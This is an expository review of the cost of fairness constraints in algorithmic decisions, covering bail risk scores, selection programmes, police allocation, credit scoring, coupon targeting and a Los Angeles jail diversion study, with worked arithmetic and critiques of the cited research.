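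Error rates can improve even when a policy gets worse. In the 2018 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel degraded the Broward County risk scores for black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. This lowered the false positive rate by moving people below the threshold. The rate matched that for white defendants only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than chance. At that point, a randomly chosen reoffender outscored a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%. This weakens the argument, made by Hardt and colleagues among others, that requiring equal error rates gives an organisation an incentive to improve its predictions about the group it predicts worst.

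The same arithmetic shows why single thresholds also call for caution. In the example with equal base rates, the members of the first group may really be indistinguishable, or someone may have discarded the information that would have told them apart, so that none of them exceeded the threshold. The scores would be calibrated in both cases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare the second case to redlining, in which American lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood and so turned down creditworthy people from minorities. A gap in error rates doesn't show which explanation is right, but it can be a reason to examine how the scores were made.

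### Can parity leave every group worse off?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that parity not only reduces overall value but typically harms every group. With c at 0.25 in Broward County, they calculate that the best thresholds under predictive equality are 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and under statistical parity 31% and 16%. (Each pair is reversed in the 2018 text, but only this order fits its conclusion that white defendants face too strict a threshold.) Under these thresholds, white defendants with a 20% risk are jailed even though the benefit does not justify it, and black defendants with a 28% risk go free. If the victims of those released would mostly be black, black communities bear the harm.

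Medical screening is the clearest example. A 2023 version of this example uses a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults and a recommendation to test anyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes. That threshold would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would screen 75% of each group. Asian Americans with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, while white Americans with a 1.2% risk would have a test that isn't worthwhile for them. Everyone whose decision changes is worse off in expectation, and nobody gains, because tests are not scarce and skipping one doesn't free it for another patient.

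The training programme gives the opposite result. Its 30 swaps lower the expected successes in group A from 120 to 96 and raise those in group B from 40 to 58. The price of fairness is 6 successes, the difference between group A's loss of 24 and group B's gain of 18. When people compete for something they want, an adjustment can lower the total and still benefit one group.

Bail falls between these cases. The claim holds if each community bears both the crimes and the detentions of its own members, and if every community uses the same c to weigh them. Corbett-Davies and Goel support the first condition with evidence that victims of violent crime usually know the offender. The second condition is more doubtful, and they acknowledge that detaining a black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one. If so, c differs between the groups, and the policy with the highest value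 has separate thresholds even without a fairness constraint.

The effect of a fairness rule in online advertising also depends on who pays for it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) summarises simulations of platforms that must distribute advertisements for jobs, housing or credit fairly when one group is more expensive to reach. The fairness rules often made some groups worse off and none better off. Making the platform bear the cost instead of its users prevented this.

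### The case for error-rate metrics

Defenders of error-rate metrics focus on the people a policy misclassifies. ProPublica argued, as *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) restates it, that a tool that makes more mistakes about one group harms that group relative to the others. Infra-marginality explains why 32% of black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime were above the Broward County threshold, compared with 14% of their white counterparts, but the explanation does not lessen the harm to those who are jailed.

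Critics answer that the complaint misunderstands risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) considers a teacher who applies one marking rubric to two classes, one of which produces more work that deserves a B. The classes will have different rates of undeserved Bs, but a student's chance of an error does not depend on the class's rate. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses a similar example by the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which an algorithm applies one threshold to people in two rooms. The error rates will often differ between the rooms, but this does not seem unfair to anyone.

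The analogy is weaker for race than for rooms, because a room has no history. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute group differences in reoffending to past social and economic discrimination, though they deny that altering the scores would lead to better policy. A defender can accept that the scores are accurate and still object that most of the harm from acting on them falls on innocent members of a disadvantaged group. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, a law article, similarly distinguishes precision, which concerns what to believe about a person, from error rates, which concern fairness. It also argues that anti-discrimination law is less of an obstacle to using race in algorithms than many assume.

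It is also not obvious that calibration should replace equal error rates. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and doubts that algorithms are different. The objection that parity can harm everyone is also weaker for those who treat fairness as a comparison between people or groups, a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. On that view, a policy can become fairer while becoming worse, although this alone is not a reason to adopt the policy.

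The critics are right that a gap in error rates does not show that a policy applies different standards, but they have not shown that the burden this gap creates is acceptable. Separate thresholds are one way to reduce that burden, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest three others that keep a single threshold. A court can collect better data to make fewer mistakes, raise the threshold for everyone to detain fewer people by mistake, or replace jail with community supervision to make each mistake less harmful.

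## What makes the price large or small

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that separate thresholds reduce expected value. The size of the reduction varies widely, depending on how many people the adjustment swaps and how much the two people in each swap differ in their chance of success. An organisation can estimate both from its own scores before it makes the adjustment.

### Why small adjustments are cheap

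Suppose a programme with a fixed number of places scores people by their chance of success and admits everyone who scores above a threshold t. Near t, group A has fA people per unit of score and group B has fB, so a band of scores 0.01 wide contains 0.01 × fA people from group A. To move m places from group A to group B with the smallest loss of value, the programme drops the m members of group A with the lowest scores above t and admits the m members of group B with the highest scores below it.

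The m people from group A have scores between t and t + m/fA, with an average of t + m/(2fA). The m people from group B have scores between t − m/fB and t, with an average of t − m/(2fB). The average swap therefore loses m/(2fA) + m/(2fB), and m swaps lose

loss ≈ m²/2 × (1/fA + 1/fB).

The formula is approximate because it treats fA and fB as constant over the range of scores that the swaps cover.

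If both groups have 1,000 people per unit of score, 30 swaps lose 0.9 expected successes and 60 swaps lose 3.6. Doubling the swaps quadruples the loss because the programme has to go further from the threshold to find people. The first swap involves two people who are practically tied, so it loses almost nothing. The 30th replaces someone 0.03 above the threshold with someone 0.03 below it, which loses 0.06 expected successes. An organisation that closes only half of a gap in selection rates therefore loses about a quarter of what it would lose by closing the whole gap.

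The training programme in the worked example did not have this advantage. Its threshold lies between the 60% and 80% bands, so every swap, including the first, replaces someone at 80% with someone at 60% and loses 0.2 successes. Sixty swaps would therefore lose only twice as many successes as 30. Coarse scores like these can exaggerate the price. Suppose the people in the 80% band are actually spread evenly between 70% and 90%, and those in the 60% band between 50% and 70%. With a finer score, the programme could swap people close to 70%, and 30 swaps would lose about 1.5 successes instead of 6. Without an adjustment it would still admit the same 200 people, so V0 would not change.

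Swaps also lose more successes if one group has few members near the threshold. With fB at 100 instead of 1,000, the programme has to go 0.3 below the threshold to find 30 people in group B, and the swaps lose about 5 successes instead of 0.9.

The same reasoning applies when the number of places can vary. If Wattenberg and colleagues' simulated bank lowered one group's threshold from a 70% to a 68% chance of repayment, it would lose about $10 on each extra loan. If the bank lowered the threshold to 66%, it would make about twice as many extra loans and lose about $20 on each. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use this property in a lending model where the slope of the lender's loss is zero at the break-even threshold.

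A similar pattern appears in research on individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of selection, whatever their group. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows the chance of receiving one of two options to change by at most L per unit of distance between two people. The policy then cannot switch abruptly at the threshold and may have to randomise the option given to people within a distance of 1/L of it. Few people are that close to the threshold, and the choice between the options makes little difference for them, so once L is large enough the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L².

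When many people score near the decision threshold, the price of a group adjustment is lower and the price of a similarity rule is higher. A group adjustment has to change the decisions for a certain number of people, and where scores are dense, those people are closer to the threshold. A similarity rule affects people whose scores fall within a band of a certain width, and a dense band contains more people.

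### Upper limits on the cost

For a fixed number of places, Goethals and colleagues derive a maximum for each of the cost's two factors: the share of people swapped and the average loss per swap.

Under statistical parity, the share swapped follows directly from the gap. Each swap narrows the gap by 1/NA + 1/NB, where NA and NB are the group sizes, so

share swapped = gap in selection rates × group A's share of the population × group B's share.

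In the training programme this is 0.125 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.03, or 30 people in 1,000. Other metrics require more information, but three limits always apply when there are two groups. Each swap takes a place from a selected person in one group and gives it to an unselected person in the other, so the share swapped cannot exceed the selection rate, the share of people left out, or the smaller group's share of the population.

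The largest loss a swap can cause depends on the measure. A swap loses at most one true case, so recall falls by at most the share swapped divided by the base rate, and precision falls by at most the share swapped divided by the selection rate. Accuracy falls by at most twice the share swapped, because each lost true case adds two errors. Goethals and colleagues overlook this and give the constant as 1 instead of 2. If 30 swaps among 1,000 people each lose a true case, accuracy falls by 6 points, but a constant of 1 would allow a fall of only 3. They also interchange the constants for the false positive and false negative rates, which should be 1/(1 − base rate) and 1/base rate, respectively.

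The training programme shows how loose the limits are. Its base rate is 47.5%, so swapping 3% of applicants can lower recall by at most 0.03/0.475, or 6.3 points. Recall actually falls by 1.3 points. The limit is five times too high because it assumes that each swap loses a whole success, but these swaps lose only 0.2 successes each on average. If the share of applicants swapped were unknown, the limit would have to use the 20% selection rate instead. That gives 42 points, which is more than the programme's entire recall of 33.7%.

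Goethals and colleagues conclude that the price of fairness is small when the selection rate is very low. This is true in points of recall, but not necessarily as a share of value. With places for 2% of its applicants, the programme can achieve at most 4.2 points of recall, so it cannot lose more than that, but it could still lose all of it, which would be a relative price of 100%. The limits are more useful when capacity is high. A programme that admits 95% of applicants can swap at most 5% of them, so its precision cannot fall by more than 5.3 points, whatever the scores are.

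### Experiments on base rates, noise, group size and capacity

In 2024 Goethals and colleagues also measured the price of fairness on six datasets. They trained a model on each and selected the highest-scoring people, then used group thresholds to select the same number fairly. They repeated this at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. The losses below are averages over these rates.

| Outcome predicted | Disadvantaged group and its share | Base-rate gap | Precision lost, statistical parity | Precision lost, equal opportunity |
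|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (US census) | Women, 33% | 19 points | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Low risk of reoffending (COMPAS) | Black defendants, 60% | 25 points | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| High-level occupation (Dutch census) | Women, 50% | 30 points | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Passing the bar exam (US law students) | Non-white students, 16% | 20 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Wearing earrings (celebrity photographs) | Men, 39% | 30 points | 6.9 points | 0.9 points |
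| Skin cancer (skin photographs) | Black patients, 32% | 4 points | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |

The datasets differ in several ways, so the researchers altered the US income data one feature at a time. Bringing the groups' base rates closer together reduced the value lost to the fairness adjustment, especially for statistical parity, because a policy that selects likely true cases then selects the groups at more similar rates even without the adjustment.

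Removing some of the women also lowered the cost, because the share swapped for a given gap depends, in the formula, on the product of the two groups' population shares. That product is 0.25 for groups of equal size but only 0.09 if one group makes up a tenth of the population. Unequal group sizes may also be why the law students' cost was so low despite a 20-point difference in base rates.

A low price of fairness can result from poor predictions. Adding random noise to everyone's features also lowered the price, but no organisation should want to lower it this way. Noise makes people's scores more alike, so each swap loses less, but the policy also selects fewer true cases to begin with. If the training programme's model could not tell applicants apart at all, any 200 of them would yield an expected 95 successes, and the price would be zero. The programme would still be worse off than under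 statistical parity with its present model, which yields 154.

The price of fairness depended heavily on capacity. It was typically low when the programme selected very few or nearly all people, and highest when it selected about as many as a classifier would without a capacity limit. Perfect prediction gives the simplest example. Take two groups of equal size, with base rates of 60% and 40%, and require statistical parity. If the programme has places for 40% of people or fewer, it can fill them all with true cases, drawn equally from both groups, so the price is zero. If it has places for 50%, it would select exactly the true cases without parity, but parity makes it miss 5 true cases per 100 people, a tenth of all true cases. If it has places for 60% or more, it can select every true case even with parity, so the price is zero again.

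Precision did not always follow the bell shape. It sometimes fell sharply at low selection rates while recall and accuracy barely changed. In the COMPAS data, the loss of precision was greatest at low selection rates, even though about half of the defendants were true cases. Precision can fall much more than recall because it is a share of the people selected, who are few at low selection rates, while recall is a share of all true cases. For example, if a programme admits 10 of 1,000 applicants and an adjustment means that 2 fewer of those admitted are true cases, precision falls by 20 points. If 475 of the applicants are true cases, recall falls by only 0.4 points.

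Precision is the better guide for an organisation with few places, because gross value is proportional to precision when capacity is fixed. Other researchers found a price close to zero in four public programmes, but Goethals and colleagues found a negligible price at very low capacity only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model predicted well.

A large gap does not guarantee a high price either. At one capacity level in the income data, the unadjusted policy was very unequal, but equalising it hardly changed precision. The adjustment needed many swaps, but each one reduced precision very little.

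### When the model predicts one group less well

Equal opportunity had a lower price of fairness than statistical parity in all six datasets, mostly because it required fewer swaps. This can change if the features are much less informative about one group. When the researchers added noise only to the women's features, the price rose for both metrics, but much faster for equal opportunity.

Bachmat and Livni Navon explain this in their 2026 theory of limited resources. Suppose two groups have 900 applicants each, 90 of whom would succeed, and a programme has 90 places. In group A, the model identifies 90 people with an 80% chance of success. It cannot distinguish between individuals in group B, so it gives each of them a 10% chance. Giving every place to group A maximises expected successes, at 72. Statistical parity gives 45 places to each group, which reduces expected successes to 36 + 4.5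 = 40.5.

Equal opportunity requires the same number of successes in both groups, because the groups have the same number of true cases. A place in group A yields eight times as many successes as a place in group B, so group B must get eight times as many places, or 80 of the 90. Each group then has 8 successes, for a total of 16. The price is 44% of gross value under statistical parity and 78% under equal opportunity. When true cases are rare, the less informative the model's predictions are for group B, the more places equal opportunity gives that group, and the price can approach 100% of gross value.

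Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two alternatives with a guaranteed minimum value. The first adapts proportional fairness by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the groups' success rates, weighted by group size. With two groups of equal size, it keeps at least half of the best policy's value. The second, "achievable equal opportunity", counts only the true cases that each group could gain if it received all the places, which is 72 for group A and 9 for group B. It then gives each group the same share of its own count. With two groups, it also keeps at least half of the best policy's value.

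In the example, both alternatives give each group 45 places. They lose less value because they meet a weaker standard, with recall of 40% in group A and 5% in group B. Better information about group B would help more. If the model could also identify 90 people in group B with an 80% chance of success, the programme could split its places evenly, satisfy both metrics and still expect 72 successes.

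### Scarce and indivisible resources

Some organisations divide a resource among places before they know who will need it, as in the Philadelphia police study by Elzayn and colleagues. The districts together had 564 reported crimes a day, with an average of 43.5 in one district and 11.4 in another, and each officer could catch at most one offender a day.

To find V0, the researchers assigned officers one at a time to the district where the next officer was most likely to catch someone. To find Vf, they assumed that one district had the highest chance of catching an offender and fixed its number of officers. The tolerated gap set a minimum and a maximum for every other district, and they assigned the remaining officers one at a time within those limits. They repeated this for every district and every number of officers, and kept the best result.

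The price generally fell as the force grew, so it reached zero at a smaller tolerance with 400 officers than with 50. Part of the reason is that officers can't be divided. In the district with 11.4 crimes a day, one officer changes the chance of catching an offender by about nine percentage points, so a small force cannot closely equalize the chances across districts and may have to leave officers unassigned to meet a strict target. At tolerances between three and four percentage points, however, the price was higher with 200 officers than with 100, because the additional officers improved the best unadjusted assignment but not the best fair one. The study treated all reported offences, from arson to gambling, as equally important, so its figures are better evidence of how the price varies with resources than of what the price would be for a real police force.

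Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) followed up with general limits and a small example in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*. Two villages share two generators, each of which can power one house, and a committee must place them before it knows where a storm will strike. In any week, village A has a 40% chance of two houses losing power, and village B has a 70% chance of three houses losing power. Placing both generators in village B powers an expected 1.4 houses but never helps anyone in village A. Placing one in each village powers an expected 1.1 houses, a loss of 21%. A house that needs power then gets it 50% of the time in village A and 33% of the time in village B, which still leaves a gap of 17 percentage points.

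A lottery eliminates the gap and reduces the loss to 17%. If the committee puts one generator in village B and places the other at random, with an 80% chance of village A, every house that needs power has a 40% chance of getting it. The expected number of houses with power is 1.16.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, with whole units and no lotteries, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% however large a gap the organisation tolerates, unless it drops the fairness requirement altogether. With divisible units or lotteries, the loss is at most 100% minus the tolerated gap. This guarantee is weak, since a tolerance of ten points still allows a loss of 90%.

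The price of fairness is zero if units are divisible and demand in every region has the same continuous distribution, apart from scale. If one region's demand is twice another's, the best allocation sends it twice as much, so people in both regions have the same chance of being served without any fairness adjustment. Exponential distributions, which researchers often use to model demand, always meet this condition on demand.

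### Conditions for a low or high price

An organisation can check the following conditions before it calculates V0 and Vf. They interact, so closing a large gap may still reduce value only slightly if many people from both groups have scores near the threshold.

| What to check | Price tends to be low | Price tends to be high |
|---|---|---|
| Scores near the threshold | Many people from both groups are just above and below it | Few people are near it, or it falls between wide score bands |
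| Size of the adjustment | The gap is small, or the organisation closes only part of it | The gap is large and the organisation closes all of it |
| Base rates | Similar in both groups | Far apart, especially under statistical parity |
| Group sizes | One group is a small part of the population | The groups are of similar size |
| Capacity | Far from the share of true cases, with good predictions | Close to the share of true cases |
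| Quality of prediction | Similar for both groups (but if it is poor for both, V0 is low too) | Much worse for one group, especially under equal opportunity |
| Units of the resource | Divisible, or the organisation can use a lottery | A few whole units for many groups |
| Uncertain demand | Same pattern in every group, apart from its scale | Different patterns in different groups |

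## Lending and online retail: the price in money

Lenders and retailers can state the price of fairness in money if they know roughly what each kind of mistake costs them. When researchers did this for loans and coupons, fairness adjustments usually reduced profit by a much larger percentage than they reduced accuracy. Some of that difference is real, and some depends on the base used to calculate each percentage.

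### From errors to money

Suppose 1,000 people each apply for a loan of €1,000, and 800 would repay. A repaid loan earns the lender €266 in interest, and a default costs the lender €275 on average. These rates come from *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021), which compares fairness methods for lenders. The paper assumes a default costs the lender nothing 55% of the time, the whole loan 10% of the time, and otherwise some share in between, with every share equally likely.

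A cost matrix lists what each kind of error costs:

| | Bank approves | Bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant would repay | No error | €266 of interest missed |
| Applicant would default | €275 lost | No error |

The bank multiplies the cost of each kind of error by the number of those errors. Without an adjustment, it approves 640 people who repay and 60 who default, and refuses 160 who would have repaid. Its errors therefore cost 160 × €266 + 60 × €275 = €59,060. With perfect decisions it would have earned 800 × €266 = €212,800, so its profit is €153,740.

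After a fairness adjustment, the bank still makes 700 loans, but 620 people repay and 80 default. Its errors now cost €69,880 and its profit falls to €142,920, so the price of fairness is €10,820. That is 7.0% of the original profit, or an 18.3% increase in the cost of errors. Accuracy falls from 78% to 74%.

If one group takes out larger loans or spends more per purchase, the organisation needs a separate cost matrix for each group. An adjustment can then cost money without increasing the number of errors, by shifting errors to the group where each one costs more.

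### Seven sets of loan records

Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight adjustment methods on seven datasets, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. They defined the fairness gap as the average of the group differences in false positive rate and recall. They measured ranking accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model scores a random repayer above a random defaulter. The table shows average changes relative to models without an adjustment.

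| Method | What it adjusts | AUC | Profit | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Data | −3.2% | −23.0% | −61.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | Data | +0.8% | −10.6% | −4.5% |
| Prejudice remover | Training | +0.4% | −4.3% | −9.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −0.2% | −13.9% | −3.0% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Training | −3.0% | −7.3% | +20.9% |
| Reject option classification | Scores | −8.6% | −30.7% | −74.6% |
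| Equalized odds processor | Scores | −16.2% | −59.7% | +11.1% |
| Platt scaling by group | Scores | −0.5% | −27.0% | +108.5% |
| Average | | −3.8% | −22.1% | −1.5% |

The average fall of 3.8% in AUC understates how much ranking ability the models lost, because a model that ranks people at random already scores 0.5. The unadjusted models averaged about 0.75, so the fall removed about 11% of their advantage over random ranking. Profit still fell twice as much, by 22%. AUC covers the whole ranking, whereas profit depends on the bank's decisions and on what its mistakes cost.

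Three of the eight methods widened the gap they were supposed to close, so the 22% is not a price of fairness. One of them, Platt scaling, cost 27% of profit and more than doubled the gap.

The definition of profit also tends to inflate the percentages. Kozodoi and colleagues count the interest from approved customers who repay, then subtract the interest missed on refused customers who would have repaid, so refusing a good customer counts twice. In the worked example, their formula would give a profit of €111,180 before the adjustment and €95,040 after it, a fall of 14.5%, which is twice the fall in the bank's actual profit.

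Results also varied widely between datasets. Reject option classification takes the applicants whose scores are close to the threshold, approves those from the disadvantaged group and refuses the rest. Its effect on profit ranged from no loss to a loss of almost half.

| Loan records | Applicants | Default rate | Under 25 | Profit per euro, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 30% | 19% | 4.9 → 2.5 cents | −48% |
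| Benelux lender | 3,123 | 33% | 12% | 6.6 → 5.0 cents | −24% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 23,531 | 23% | 14% | 6.4 → 5.2 cents | −20% |
| UK lender | 30,000 | 4% | 20% | 1.8 → 1.8 cents | About 0% |
| PAKDD competition | 50,000 | 26% | 11% | 1.4 → 0.8 cents | −42% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 7% | 2% | 4.1 → 3.9 cents | −4% |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 8% | 4% | 3.7 → 3.5 cents | −5% |

(The 30.7% in the first table is larger than the average of these changes because it averages percentages from individual trials, and a trial with little profit to begin with can produce a very large one.)

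The method cost less than 5% of profit in the three datasets where fewer than a tenth of borrowers defaulted, and at least 20% in the other four. When defaults are rare, both the person who gains a loan and the person who loses one would probably repay, so swapping them costs the lender little. The same loss is also a larger share of profit when profit is small. In the PAKDD data, the adjustment cost only 0.6 cents per euro, but the lender was earning 1.4 cents.

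Moldovan (2022) found a similar contrast in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*. At a Romanian bank where 5.7% of borrowers defaulted, reject option classification narrowed the gap in approval rates between applicants under 25 and older applicants from 59 points to one and cut profit by 2.5%. Only 4% of applicants were under 25, so closing the gap with a fixed number of loans would mean moving loans from about 2% of applicants to others. In the German credit data, the method narrowed a gap of 26 points to four and cut profit by 24%. The profit figures appear to be per unit lent, which would mean they leave out any change in the amount of lending.

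### Why a ready-made method can cost more than necessary

Kozodoi and colleagues also traced the best trade-offs they found between profit and fairness. Compared with the most profitable model, reducing the error-rate gap to below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit, or at most about one cent per euro. Eliminating the gap cost more than 35% of profit.

The 4.9% is encouraging, but the target was easy because the unadjusted models already had an average gap below 0.2 in three of the seven datasets. The researchers also picked the frontier from results on their test data, which favours methods that happened to do well there. The German test set contained 400 people, only about 76 of them under 25. A lender that had to choose its method in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

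The 4.9% loss is still far below the 30.7% average loss from reject option classification. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that the frontier depends on the population, the payoffs and the fairness metric, but not on the technique used to reach it. Any loss beyond what the frontier requires is therefore avoidable in principle.

Some of the difference arises because a method closes more of the gap than the organisation wanted. Reject option classification reduced the error-rate gap to about 0.05 on average, well below 0.2. Other methods are designed for a different metric, as reweighing is for statistical parity and Platt scaling is for calibration within each group.

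A method can also move the groups' thresholds by the wrong amounts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are under 25, and closing a gap in approval rates requires thresholds ten points apart. If reject option classification uses a band centred on the break-even score, it raises the threshold for older applicants by five points and lowers the one for younger applicants by five. When scores are equally dense in both groups, the loss is proportional to the number of people in each group times the square of the distance its threshold moves:

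900 × 5² + 100 × 5² = 25,000.

The bank could instead raise the older group's threshold by one point and lower the younger group's by nine. This closes the same gap, but the loss is proportional to

900 × 1² + 100 × 9² = 9,000.

The symmetrical band costs almost three times as much because it refuses so many people from the larger group. Searching for the most profitable combination of the band's centre and width could avoid this.

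A method's settings matter for the same reason. Kozodoi and colleagues chose them based on profit, which favours a weak fairness penalty. That may be why the prejudice remover kept most of the profit but narrowed the gap by only 9%.

The baseline may also fall short of the frontier. The prejudice remover earned more than the average unadjusted model in five of the seven datasets, so that average was not the best available policy. A lender with such a baseline may be able to reduce a gap at no cost. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that many equally accurate models can exist for the same task, some with smaller disparities than others. In the United States, a plaintiff can challenge a lender's model by identifying an alternative that serves the business equally well with less disparate impact. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) applies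 a search for such alternatives to mortgage lending. For a simple scorecard, a lender can also compute the trade-off between predictive performance and fairness directly, using the optimisation method in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025).

### Coupons at an online retailer

In a study published in 2021, researchers used a week of browsing data from 2019 from Digitec Galaxus, the largest online retailer in Switzerland, to predict which visitors would leave without buying anything, so that the retailer could offer them a coupon. A coupon for someone who would have bought anyway wastes money, and failing to offer one to someone about to leave can lose a sale. The researchers estimated the costs of these errors from typical profit margins in the industry, separately for men and women. Failing to offer a coupon to a man who was about to leave cost an estimated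 $4.24, a high figure because men were expected to spend more.

The unadjusted model offered coupons to men 7.7 percentage points more often than to women. Removing gender from the data reduced the gap only to 3.1 points, because browsing behaviour still carried information about gender. Reject option classification reduced it to 0.1 points but raised the average cost of errors from $0.508 to $0.551 per session, or 8.5%. When the researchers aimed for equalized odds instead, their measure of the error-rate gap fell from 12.7 points to 2.8, and the cost rose by 9.1% to $0.554.

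The adjustment for statistical parity had the following effects on each group:

| | Share offered a coupon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 83.7% → 89.1% | 83.3% → 80.9% |
| Men | 91.5% → 88.9% | 79.9% → 79.3% |

About four fifths of the sessions belonged to men, so overall accuracy fell by only about one point. That raised the error rate from roughly 19.4% to 20.4%, or 5% more errors. The rest of the 8.5% increase in cost came from a higher average cost per error. Men received fewer unnecessary coupons, but the retailer missed more sales to them, at $4.24 each. This shift accounted for 76.7% of the added cost, even though accuracy for men barely changed.

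Like the 18.3% in the loan example, the 8.5% is an increase in the cost of errors, not a loss of 8.5% of the retailer's profit. The increase of 4.3 cents per session is easier to interpret. Better predictions could reduce it, but the researchers calculated that statistical parity would still cost 2.1 cents per session with perfect predictions, because the retailer would have to give women some unnecessary coupons to match the rate for men.

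The retailer may not have needed full parity, since women already received coupons at about 92% of the rate for men, well above the 80% rule's threshold.

The estimates are also imprecise because the cleaned data contained only 400 sessions. Each test used 80 of them, about 16 of which belonged to women. The researchers repeated the analysis with 30 random splits, but these reused the same 400 sessions.

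### Assumed costs and missing responses

The loan and coupon studies simulated decisions on past data. Lenders usually observe repayment only for people they approved, so they have little information on whether many of the applicants newly approved under an adjustment would repay. The coupon data show who left without buying, but not which of them would have bought with a coupon. The simulations also leave out customers' responses, such as applying to a competitor after being refused a loan.

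The assumed costs can determine whether a loan is profitable. Counting interest once, the rates in the benchmark by Kozodoi and colleagues imply that a bank breaks even on an applicant with a 51% chance of repaying. Moldovan's rates, a 34% return and a 90% loss on default, put the break-even point at 73%. An adjustment that approves applicants with a 60% chance of repaying would therefore raise profit under the benchmark's rates but lower it under Moldovan's.

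The relative price is meaningless in Bansal (2025), *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, because the unadjusted policy loses money. With synthetic applicants, 10% interest and a 70% loss on default, that policy loses $180,000, and the policy with equal approval rates by race loses $450,000. The formula 1 − Vf/V0 then gives a price of −150%, which wrongly implies that the adjustment made money. A lender free to refuse everyone could avoid any loss, so its V0 cannot be a loss of $180,000.

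### Newer evidence on credit, insurance and pricing

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used actual repayments instead of assumed costs in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, which covers 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform. To comply with the law, the platform's model did not use race or gender. Loans to Black borrowers earned an annual return of 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

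Coots and colleagues rebuilt the risk model and found that it underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, but the approval rate would have fallen by three percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women. This is further evidence that lending decisions can change in financially important ways even when ranking accuracy barely changes. It also suggests that excluding race and gender, which is itself a fairness requirement, can cost money. However, the researchers did not calculate the platform's total profit under the alternative model. They also had to infer race and gender from names and locations, which may have led them to understate the differences.

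Other recent work supports the finding that a partial adjustment can be cheap. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measured how much rejected mortgage applicants would have to change, such as by raising their income, to gain approval. Women needed to change more than men. One adjustment cut this gap by more than half, while predictive performance changed modestly and loan losses stayed broadly stable. A stricter version, which accounted for how one financial change affects another, cut the gap by more than 90% but increased loan losses. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell under both but remained positive.

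Simulated markets give similar results. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025), a regulator taxes lenders according to how unequally they serve different income groups. The tax raised a fairness score for credit from 0.660 to 0.767, while profit stayed near its untaxed level. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), approving creditworthy people from both groups at similar rates was close to what a profit-maximising lender would do anyway.

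*Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) shows that a fairness requirement can increase profit when a seller has estimated demand poorly. Suppose two groups of customers each buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and the product costs nothing to make. The best price for both is 50, which earns 2,500 per group. If noisy data lead the seller to charge one group 40 and the other 60, it earns 2,400 from each. Requiring equal prices could bring both back to 50 and raise total profit from 4,800 to 5,000. The price of fairness is negative here only because the seller's original prices were not the best ones. If the estimates were accurate and the groups' demand differed, the same requirement would reduce profit.

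Insurance studies are harder to compare because they measure different losses. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) derives a limit on how much pricing accuracy an insurer gives up to meet fairness and solvency requirements. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) measures how far premiums depart from each customer's risk and how much capital the insurer needs to cover its claims. To state the price in money, an insurer would still have to work out how these changes affect sales and claims.

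## Public programmes in which the price was close to zero

Lenders lost a fifth or more of their profit in several of the simulations, but researchers found much smaller losses in public programmes that offer help to a fixed number of people. Most of this evidence comes from one research group, which worked with prosecutors in Los Angeles and then compared four other programmes.

### Jail diversion in Los Angeles

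The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for people likely to face another misdemeanour case, so it could offer them support instead of a traditional sentence. Each plan takes staff time, and about 150 seemed manageable. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) ranked 415,614 people with more than one previous case or jail booking by their risk of a new one within six months. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 had a new case or booking in the first half of 2017, a precision of 72.7% compared with a base rate of 4.4%.

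The researchers measured fairness by recall because the people who lose out are those who return and have no plan waiting. A plan for someone who never returns wastes staff time but does that person little harm. Recall was tiny in every group because there were only 150 plans for 18,374 true cases. It was also unequal, at 0.81% in the best-served group and 0.66% among white people, and Hispanic people were considerably under-represented.

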